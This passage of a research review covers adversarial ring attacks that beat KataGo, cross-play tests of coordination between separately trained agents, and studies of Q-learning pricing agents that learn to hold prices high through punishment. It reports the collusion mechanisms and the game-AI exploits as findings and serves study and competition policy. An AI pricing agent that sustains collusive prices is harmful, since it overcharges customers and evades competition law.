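Self-play probably explains why KataGo had so little practice with ring attacks, but the nine-round experiment suggests a second cause. By the end, the defender had played huge numbers of games against ring attacks, and it still lost to a variant that a human would find no harder to stop. The way neural networks generalise may explain why practice with some rings did not carry over to others. More varied opponents would supply more examples, but the network would not necessarily learn a general rule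 from them.

### Why the zero-sum guarantee did not help

In Go, the minimax guarantee applies only to a policy at or near equilibrium. If each side plays black half the time, such a policy would win at least about half its games against any opponent. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo fell about 47 percentage points below that minimum, out of a possible 50.

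Self-play gave little sign of this. Wu has guessed that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. At that rate, losing every such game would lower KataGo's win rate in training by less than 0.1 percentage points. Both copies of KataGo may also misjudge the ring, so the error may not put either at a disadvantage. But an adversary can try to create a ring in every game. The Goofspiel experiment showed the same kind of gap, though there it came from bids the agents never reached.

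### When rare opponents matter

KataGo's users had little reason to notice these weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. Average strength is a reasonable measure for a player who wants a strong practice partner, and the weaknesses hardly affect it as long as almost nobody exploits them.

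That reasoning holds only if opponents are not looking for weaknesses or have no way to find them. Once an attack is public, the share of opponents who use it can grow, especially if they gain something by winning. The first ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, but Pelrine could learn the attack from its game records. Someone who can run a private copy of the agent can also practise against it for as long as they like and then win the first game that counts.

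The average is also a poor guide where a single failure can do serious harm, even if nobody causes it deliberately. Wang and colleagues give automated trading and self-driving cars as examples. A driving policy that misjudges one junction layout in 10,000 could have an excellent average and still cause a fatal crash.

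## Pairing agents from separate training runs in cooperative games

An agent trained by self-play can also fail with unfamiliar partners who share its goal. In a fully cooperative game, all players share one reward, so nobody gains by finding an agent's weaknesses. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that without this incentive, self-play stops producing varied experience. Once two copies have found a good way of working together, neither gains by switching to another on its own. They can learn to work together very well without learning anything about how other partners might play.

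### Cross-play as an experiment

Researchers test for this with cross-play:

1. Train several pairs of agents on the same game with the same algorithm, changing only the random seed.
2. Let each original pair play together, and average the scores.
3. Swap the partners, so that each agent plays with agents from other runs, and average again.
4. Compare the two averages.

All the agents were trained the same way, so a large drop in performance after swapping partners suggests that their habits are incompatible, not that they lack skill.

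Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early version of this test, which they called joint-policy correlation. They arranged the scores in a grid, with a row for each run that supplied the first player and a column for each run that supplied the second. Pairs trained together lie on the diagonal. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O is the average off it, the proportional loss is (D − O) / D.

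The agents moved around small grid worlds and could see only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent that hit the other twice with a beam of light earned a point and sent the other back to a starting point. In gathering, the agents collected apples, and in pathfind each had to reach a destination. The scores are the two agents' combined rewards.

| Game | Original pairs | Swapped partners | Loss |
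|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

Laser tag leaves room for cooperation because an agent loses no points when it is hit, so two agents can both score well if they keep running into each other. The agents probably learned where to expect their partner, which would matter more on a large map, where they see each other less. Gathering and pathfind require little coordination, and swapping partners in those games made almost no difference.

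Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents with a faster approximation of PSRO, so that each learned to play against a mixture of policies. On the largest laser-tag map, the score for agents trained together fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72, but the score for agents paired across separate runs rose from 5.71 to 15.90.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the problem with a larger variant of the two-action coordination game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

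In ordinary self-play, two agents soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and learn to avoid the tenth, which pays only 0.9. Which of the nine they choose depends on chance, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that a stranger can pick out from the payoffs alone.

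Other-play, Hu and colleagues' remedy, changes what the agent maximises. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π that earns the most with a copy of itself. Other-play looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the expected reward of the pair and φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine levers that pay 1, but it has to leave the tenth in place. If π always chooses the third lever, its shuffled partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the pair earns 0.11 on average. If π chooses the tenth lever, its partner does too, and the pair earns 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way chose the tenth lever and kept earning 0.9 when they met agents from other runs.

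Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer cannot do better by choosing a different learning rule. The proof assumes that both know the game's symmetries and share no other cues, such as the order of the levers on the wall. People often share such cues. Without them, other-play still needs something in the game to tell the options apart. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, it could do no better than choose at random, for an expected reward of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes supplying the missing cue by letting each agent observe what its partner is attending to.

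### Secret codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand but their own. Together they try to stack five cards in order in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The game ends after three wrong plays.

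Because hints are scarce, agents benefit from giving them extra meanings. One agent trained by Hu and colleagues used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

Other-play disrupts such codes by randomly shuffling the colours for each agent separately in every training game. A rule such as "blue means discard" then fails, because one agent's blue may be the other's red. Hu and colleagues applied other-play to two self-play methods, one of which also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. They trained twelve agents per method, varying the network's size and layout as well as the random seed.

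| Training | Original pairs | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play with their original partners. Card prediction helped slightly more than other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards instead of private signals. Other-play also leaves some of these signals intact. For example, one agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not affect that rule.

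Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead trained a series of agents in which the first plays at random and each later agent learns to partner the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method and got very low cross-play scores, but Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the agents at the same time. This method needs no list of symmetries, but designers still have to agree on how the first agent plays. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn useful symmetries from the game instead of supplying them by hand.

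#### From swapped seeds to human partners

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to each play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent's game scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks.

The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so a good cross-play score did not ensure that it could play with people. Jha and colleagues suggest that this can happen when every run learns the same convention, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen. The agents then work together perfectly but may be unable to cope with someone who walks the other way.

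Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether cross-play is too easy when agents differ only in their seed. Two companies that follow the same published method would still write different code, so the researchers varied details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule. They trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the eleven versions that played well with their original partners. Pairs of agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points, compared with 4.89 for pairs from the same version. For this method and game, at least, changing the seed was a good substitute for rewriting the code. The experiment did not include partners who learned by a different method, as people do.

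### Varied partners in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked as a test of how well agents cooperate with people, and hundreds of papers have used it since. In this version, two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish.

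Self-play agents tend to learn one half of a division of labour. *PopGen* (2026) describes a test with scripted partners that each did only part of the work. When the partner filled the pot but did not start it, the self-play agent fetched about 22 dishes per game and never started the pot either, so it served no soup. When the partner served soup but never fetched an onion, the agent did almost nothing.

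The usual remedy is to train with many partners. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, first trains several self-play agents with different seeds and saves copies from early, middle and late in their training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with these frozen copies. Agents trained with different seeds learn different conventions, and the early copies stand in for people who play badly.

Training with a population of partners works only if the population includes partners like those the agent will meet. In the *PopGen* test, an agent trained by fictitious co-play also served nothing when its partner filled the pot without starting it. When the partner did start the pot, the agent served 3.0 soups per game, compared with 5.6 for the self-play agent. An agent trained with a population designed to divide the work in different ways served 8.1.

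In another example, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who disliked onions set out to make tomato soup in a kitchen with both ingredients. The agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Every partner in its population had trained to maximise the score, so none preferred tomatoes. Adding partners trained from more seeds would probably not have helped, because they would have had the same goal.

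Designers can also deliberately make the population more varied. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each new partner to work well with itself but badly with the earlier ones, which pushes it towards a new convention. In a study with 25 people on one kitchen layout, CoMeDi was the only method to average more than the 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045).

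#### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the training partner. Their agent trained by ordinary self-play but rarely saw the same layout twice, because their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a sequence of moves that fits its partner's, but an agent that gets a new kitchen every game has to learn more general habits, such as getting out of the way.

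Jha and colleagues tested their agents with 80 people in two kitchens that the agents had never seen. Their agents scored higher than agents trained by fictitious co-play, even though those agents had trained in the test kitchens. Jha and colleagues' agents scored lower than those trained with E3T, a method that adds random moves to the training partner's play and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. But people rated them as better partners than the E3T agents and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues' agents may have lost some points by adapting to people who played inefficiently.

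*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training in varied environments does not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. The study used a simple game in which two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions but scored lower with new partners. A rule such as "go to the upper goal" works wherever the goals are, so moving the goals gives an agent no reason to abandon the rule.

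Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the layouts. They trained partners by self-play across many layouts, saved copies from three stages of training, and then trained a new agent with these copies, again across many layouts. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Removing this task lowered its cross-play scores. In the two-goal game, with new partners and new goal positions, the new agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained with varied positions alone.

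In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with this agent and one with each of five others. They earned significantly more with it than with any other agent, although four of the others had trained in the two test kitchens and it had not. They also rated it the most adaptable. This is among the best results so far with human partners, but the comparison did not include E3T, which had beaten Jha and colleagues' agents in the same two kitchens. Each game also lasted only 200 moves.

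The number of different behaviours in the population does not by itself explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the training partners disagreed about what to do in the same situation (0 means complete agreement). Their agent did better with people than CoMeDi's did, although their population scored only 0.30 and CoMeDi's scored 0.43. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also argue that more varied partners often fail to make an agent reliable with strangers. Their method blocks some situations during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner without changing the game itself. They report strong results with people.

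### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and a player who gets no such help rarely wins. In the no-press version the players cannot talk, so they have to propose and recognise alliances through their moves.

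Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly when playing with six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed when playing with six agents trained on human games. If either kind of agent had been stronger overall, it should have done well in both tests. The results suggest that each had learned conventions that worked only with agents trained the same way.

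The same team's next agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, each player then maximised

expected reward − λ · D(π, τ)

where τ is the imitating policy, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the player's policy π departs from it, and λ sets the price of departing. For a single decision, the solution is to choose each action a with a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward.

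Suppose people choose order A nine times in ten and order B one time in ten, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B 23% of the time, which is still fairly close to human play. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time. Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of λ values and used a low value for itself, so it predicted roughly human behaviour from others but could choose strong moves in response.

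In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with an equal share of about 14%. DORA averaged 13%, making it roughly an average player, although it had been dominant among its copies. A program trained simply to exploit the imitating network averaged 23%. Standard errors were about four percentage points, so the gap between that program and Diplodocus could be due to chance, but Diplodocus was clearly ahead in a larger test against other programs.

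That larger test also included an agent that started from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty. It averaged 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. The agent drifted away from human customs as it trained, so starting from human play was not enough.

### The remedies side by side

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of remedy in Hanabi. They built human-like agents as test partners by training them to imitate almost 150,000 games from hanab.live, then using self-play with a penalty like that of Diplodocus. Methods that needed human data could use only about 3,000 of these games. The table gives average scores out of 25. A team that makes three wrong plays scores zero here, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from Hu and colleagues' human test.

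| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | Yes | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | No | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play with a penalty for straying from human play | Yes | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.1 | 3.3 |

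Off-belief learning, the best method for two players, prevents secret codes more directly than other-play does. The agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed a fixed rule, which at first is to move at random. A hint from a random player carries no hidden message, so the agent relies only on what the hint literally reveals about the cards. Later rounds of training replace the random rule with the policy from the previous round, which lets some sensible conventions develop.

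Other-play's median score with two players was 19, but its average was 13.9 because some games ended in a zero. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one agent each for fictitious co-play and ordinary self-play, so small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that is much weaker than current models, on 100 games. It averaged 9.9 with two players and 14.6 with three when its instructions described the conventions used on the website.

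The penalty that worked well in Diplomacy did little in two-player Hanabi, perhaps because 1,858 games were too few to learn human conventions from. Another method clearly benefited from more data. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the imitator on the full collection, the best response to it scored 22.6 with two players and 18.8 with three, up from 19.4 and 11.9. The human-like agents scored 22.8 and 20.9 with one another. But they had learned from the same collection, whose players all followed one family of conventions, so an agent that scores well with them might still struggle with people who learned other conventions.

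## Pairing pricing algorithms from separate training runs

Two firms that sell similar products both gain from high prices, but each can also gain by undercutting the other. When a pricing agent meets an unfamiliar rival, the two may therefore fail to coordinate, or one may profit at the other's expense.

Calvano and colleagues expected coordination to be the main obstacle to transfer. They argued that in zero-sum board games, almost everything an agent learns offline, before its first real contest, carries over to new opponents. The attacks on KataGo suggest that this was too optimistic. In pricing, Calvano and colleagues argued, different pairs of agents may learn to coordinate in different ways, so what one pair learns may be of little use to another. They tested this by swapping partners between trained pairs.

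### The simulated market

In each period, the two firms set their prices at the same time. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 represents each product's quality, the 0.25 sets how strongly customers respond to prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

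If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47 and each firm would earn 0.223, according to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. This is the competitive level. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93 for each product and earn 0.338 from each. The profit gain places the firms' average profit between these two benchmarks:

profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223)

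Each firm uses a Q-learning agent that can choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The agents remember one period, so the state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The agents choose at random at first and explore less as training goes on. Training ends once neither agent's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs this way, and the average profit gain was 0.85.

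A high profit gain does not by itself show that the agents have coordinated. Most of the 15 prices are above the competitive level, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms choosing among them at random would have a profit gain of about 0.50.

### How punishment can hold prices up

Den Boer and colleagues also study a simpler version of the market with only two prices, the monopoly price (high) and the competitive price (low). The table gives one firm's profit per period.

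| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more in the current period by charging the low price.

Now suppose both firms follow a "matching" policy, charging the high price if their prices were the same last period and the low price if they differed. A firm that cuts its price once gains 0.030 in that period. Because the prices then differ, both firms charge the low price in the next period, and the firm that made the cut earns 0.115 less than if it had not. The prices now match, so both firms return to the high price. The agents value profit one period later at 95% of its face value, so the loss is worth 0.109 at the time of the cut. This is more than the 0.030 gain, so the cut is unprofitable and the high price can last.

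The agents with 15 prices behaved similarly. Calvano and colleagues forced one agent in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its own price by about 13%, to 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the agent that had cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average. Punishment should deter price cuts only if agents value future profit, and the results fit this. When the researchers lowered the weight agents gave to next period's profit from 95% to 35%, the profit gain fell to 0.16.

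Den Boer and colleagues object that a price war after a forced cut does not prove that punishment sustains the high price. In their counterexample, both firms charge the low price only after firm A has undercut firm B. If A cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price, as in the simulations. But A never responds when B cuts, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

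Such one-sided pairs were probably rare among the trained agents. Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each agent could have gained by switching to the best response to its partner. The average was 0.2%, compared with 9% for B in the counterexample.

### Swapping the partners

After training, Calvano and colleagues paired each agent with an agent from another run. They switched exploration off but let the agents keep updating their tables. The average profit gain immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and the researchers concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific".

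A profit gain of 0.20 is close to competitive pricing. The list of 15 prices does not include the exact competitive price, and if both firms charged the next price above it, their profit gain would be about 0.12. The swapped agents' profit gain was also much lower than the 0.50 they would average by choosing prices at random. Because the agents kept learning after the swap, they later recovered much of the lost profit, so the experiment does not show how the original policies would have done without further learning.

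In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) answered that question by freezing the policies. They used the same kind of market with 20 prices instead of 15, and trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels between 1.0 and 1.7. They raised product quality along with cost, so that the competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the prices needed to reach them changed. Average profit gains in training ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across the cost levels.

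They then paired agents from runs that differed only in the random seed, starting each pair from random prices. Over the first 1,000 periods, average profits were close to the competitive level. They remained close to it when the frozen agents played until their prices settled, so the agents did not simply need more time to return to high prices.

A frozen policy cannot detect an unfamiliar opponent and switch to competitive pricing, so that does not explain the low average. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that two separately trained Q-learning agents can even earn less than competitive firms if neither adapts.

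#### A rival with different costs

A firm that trains its agent offline may also be wrong about its rival's costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore paired agents that had trained at different cost levels. Each agent kept its own cost but faced a new rival whose cost differed from its training partner's. The average profit gain was 72% lower than in training, measured with the formula Lanctot and colleagues used for laser tag.

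The change in cost does not explain this drop, because each agent also faced a rival it had not trained with. Profits fell most when the two firms' costs were equal or nearly equal. When the costs were further apart, average profit was higher because the lower-cost firm earned a lot, which is not a sign of cooperation. A low-cost agent has learned to charge lower prices, so it probably undercut its new rival just by charging its usual prices.

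Neither experiment changed how customers respond to prices. Den Boer and colleagues point out that a real firm has to learn this response from its customers, which it cannot do offline. A pricing agent trained offline therefore has to rely on a guess about its market, unlike a Go program, which can practise with the exact rules of the game.

### The same price with different responses

To find out why the agents failed against opponents they had not trained with, Eschenbaum and colleagues mapped how each pair of agents behaved. Each firm has 20 possible prices, so there are 400 possible price pairs. When both policies are frozen, each price pair leads to exactly one next pair, and this step can be drawn as an arrow. Following the arrows from any starting pair eventually leads either to one pair that repeats forever or to a loop of several pairs.

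Researchers compared two pairs of pricing agents that had settled on the same high price in separate training runs. One pair eventually reached that price from any starting point. The other pair had several possible end points, so a disturbance could leave the agents stuck at a different one. When the researchers combined one agent from each pair, play again had several possible end points, but none was the high price that both agents had learned.

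For the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues describe both the matching policy and a stricter one that charges the high price only if both firms charged it last period. Two firms using the matching policy return to the high price from any starting point, while two using the strict policy stay at the high price if they start there but never return to it after either firm cuts its price. Both pairs are in equilibrium, and an observer who saw only their usual prices could not tell them apart.

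Now pair a matching firm with a strict one, and let both start at the low price:

1. The prices match, so the matching firm raises its price. The strict firm stays low. They earn 0.118 and 0.368.
2. The prices differ, so the matching firm goes back to the low price. The strict firm stays low again, and both earn 0.223.
3. The prices match again, and the cycle repeats.

The matching firm's profit averages 0.170, below the competitive profit, while the strict firm's averages 0.295. Their combined profit gain is only 0.09. In a table of averages, this would look like near-competitive pricing, although one firm does well and the other badly.

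If both firms had started at the high price, they would have stayed there, because each policy repeats the high price after a round at that price. The same should hold for any two agents that learned the same constant price. But the other three starting points in this example all lead into the loop. With 400 possible starting points, agents that begin at random will almost never start at a constant price they both learned, and agents from different runs often have no such price in common.

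Many different punishments can support the same high price, so training gives the agents little reason to learn the same responses to unusual prices. Agents that recover from disturbances as a pair may not do so with other partners. In 92% of the runs by Calvano and colleagues, the agents returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible states, but only with the partner they had trained with.

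Some learned responses go beyond what is needed to deter price cuts. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes a finding by Epivent and Lambin that Q-learning agents in this market also cut their prices after a rival raises its own. If an agent responds to any unfamiliar price by charging less, an opponent from a separate training run can set off a price war by charging the price it learned, even if that price is higher.

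### Agents that cannot see their rival's price

Eschenbaum and colleagues suspected that the agents had too much information. An agent that sees both prices can learn a separate response to each of 400 situations, and many of these responses will suit only its training partner. The researchers therefore trained agents that could see only their own last price.

At the higher cost levels, these agents still reached high profit gains in training. When the researchers froze them and paired them with agents from other training runs that had the same restriction, their profits hardly changed. The list of available prices does not explain the high profits, because random pricing at these cost levels would have earned less than competitive pricing.

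These agents transfer well because, once frozen, they do not react to their rival. Each policy is a list of 20 rules of the form "after charging this price, charge that one", so the agent follows the same sequence of prices against any rival until it reaches a constant price or a short loop. A new rival therefore faces much the same prices as the training partner did.

Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, but whether it is collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues, like Pai and colleagues, reserve the word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. A frozen agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a cut, so its high prices do not count under this definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word more broadly for any prices above the competitive level. The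 difference hardly matters to customers, who pay the high price either way.

A firm's profit depends heavily on which rival its pricing agent meets. In the two-price market, an agent that always charges the high price does well on average among agents like itself, earning 0.338 against a similar agent from another training run. In the worst case, against a rival that always undercuts it, the agent earns only 0.118, about half the competitive profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues did not test their restricted agents against a rival trained to undercut them.

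It is less clear why these agents learned high prices. The prices may be a side effect of Q-learning itself. Pai and colleagues cite work by Asker and others in which Q-learning produced prices above the competitive level even where punishment was impossible.

### How much a new rival could exploit a trained agent

Calvano and colleagues conclude that after training there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however smart the opponent. They base this on what they call the Q-loss, which is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best response to its training partner's frozen strategy. At the agents' usual prices, the average Q-loss was 0.2% in the main experiment and at most 1.2% across the combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule they tried. Averaged over all 225 states, it was 1.8% in the main experiment.

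The Q-loss measures how much payoff an agent gives up by not playing a best response to its training partner. If both agents have a small Q-loss in a two-player zero-sum game, their losses against new opponents are also limited. This guarantee doesn't extend to pricing, because both firms can lose profit at once.

A small Q-loss limits how much a newcomer could gain by replacing one agent in a trained pair while the other stays frozen. The newcomer faces the problem that the Q-loss describes, so starting from the pair's usual prices, it can earn only slightly more than the agent it replaced. But it could still greatly reduce the other agent's profit. When two firms both use the matching policy, each has a Q-loss of zero and an average profit of 0.338. If one of them instead faces a rival that always charges the low price, its average profit falls to 0.170. The rival earns 0.295, which is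 less than the 0.338 it could have earned by cooperating. A rival trying to maximize its profit against the matching policy would therefore not price this way, but a newcomer with a fixed competitive policy would still charge the low price.

Luo and colleagues tested trained agents against new rivals more directly. They produced 1,000 Q-learning policies in 500 training runs, with different learning rates and exploration schedules. For each policy, they calculated the rival's best response. If several responses were equally good for the rival, they used the one worst for the policy. They averaged the profits over all possible starting prices.

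Success with a training partner is a poor guide to whether a new rival can exploit an agent. Some policies kept earning high profits when paired with new rivals, which also earned high profits. Others had earned just as well with their training partners but did poorly against a best-responding rival. Policies trained with UCB, a method that favours actions it has tried less often, colluded well with their training partners but were exploitable more often than those trained with Q-learning.

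Luo and colleagues sorted the policies into thirds relative to one another, so these results do not show what share of Q-learning agents is seriously exploitable. They also do not directly contradict the low average Q-loss, because the Q-loss limits how much a new rival could gain, while Luo and colleagues measured the policy's own earnings against that rival, averaged over every starting point.

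### The objection that rivals share an algorithm

Den Boer and colleagues have a more basic objection to the pricing experiments. Both firms use the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same learning settings and list of prices. They also fill their tables with starting values that a firm could calculate only if it already knew how its profit depends on both prices. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

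Den Boer and colleagues argue that choosing an algorithm is a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Two firms might both profit from using Q-learning, but each might earn more by switching to another algorithm. They tested this with Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm that is more likely to choose prices that have earned high profits. The table gives the row firm's profit gain when firms value profit one period later at 99.99% of the same profit now. This gain includes profits made during learning, unlike the earlier figures.

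| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever algorithm its rival uses. This is a good reason not to deploy an untrained Q-learning agent in a real market, but it is little evidence about trained agents. The comparison covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learning agent's schedule still had it choosing at random 71% of the time, so Exp3 was mostly outperforming an agent that had barely begun to use what it had learned.

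*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also supports the objection. It models the choice of Q-learning settings as a game between the firms' designers, and finds that gradually reducing exploration, as Calvano and colleagues do, is not a best response. If both designers choose their best settings, prices end up only slightly above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

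#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the firms need not be identical, but this concerns agents that train together, so it does not help explain how agents trained separately could collude. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm half the other's cost, the profit gain was still 0.76. Den Boer and colleagues themselves expect the results to hold if firms choose their learning rates and exploration schedules separately, within reason, though they are less sure about different starting times.

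A second reply is that collusion might survive even if each firm chooses its policy strategically. Luo and colleagues found that it can survive when the firms have equal costs and keep learning, but that unequal costs largely suppress it. Their agents could choose only among variants of Q-learning, so this is a partial answer.

The problem may also extend beyond Q-learning. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a newer method that replaces the table with neural networks. Some of the agents learned to sustain high prices much faster, and in 36% of the cases tested, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. This weakens the argument that only an outdated algorithm colludes, but both firms used the same method and trained together.

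Firms could also end up with the same algorithm without agreeing to it, for instance by buying it from the same supplier, as Eschenbaum and colleagues mention. Sharing an algorithm would not be enough, however. The agents in their swapping experiment had the same algorithm, settings, prices and market but had not trained together, and they failed to keep prices high. A supplier could train two agents together and install one at each firm. Luo and colleagues found that pairs trained together can keep a profit gain above 0.80 with little or no further learning.

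Evidence from real markets gives some reason for concern. Frick cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, in which average margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted an algorithm, its margin did not change significantly. The study did not swap agents as a laboratory experiment would, and many of the stations could have kept learning from each other's prices. The change in margins also does not show which algorithms the stations used or whether competitors had the same supplier.

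Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. In their study, restricted agents that had never trained together kept prices high because they had the same limits on what they could observe. Den Boer and colleagues think an algorithm could also learn to collude with unfamiliar rivals without coordinated design. It would probably need one component that searches for a profitable shared price, another that competes, and a third that chooses between them based on the rival's behaviour.

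## How long tabular Q-learning takes

Two pricing agents that use tabular Q-learning usually need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on their policies. If a period is the time between two price changes in a real shop, learning can take decades. Collusion between such agents is a practical concern only if they could learn much faster, or do most of their learning before they enter the market.

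### One entry at a time

In each period, a Q-learning agent updates only the table entry for the current state and the price it has just charged. With n firms, m possible prices and a memory of k periods, the table has m^(nk) states and m^(nk + 1) entries. In the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, the table has 3,375 entries.

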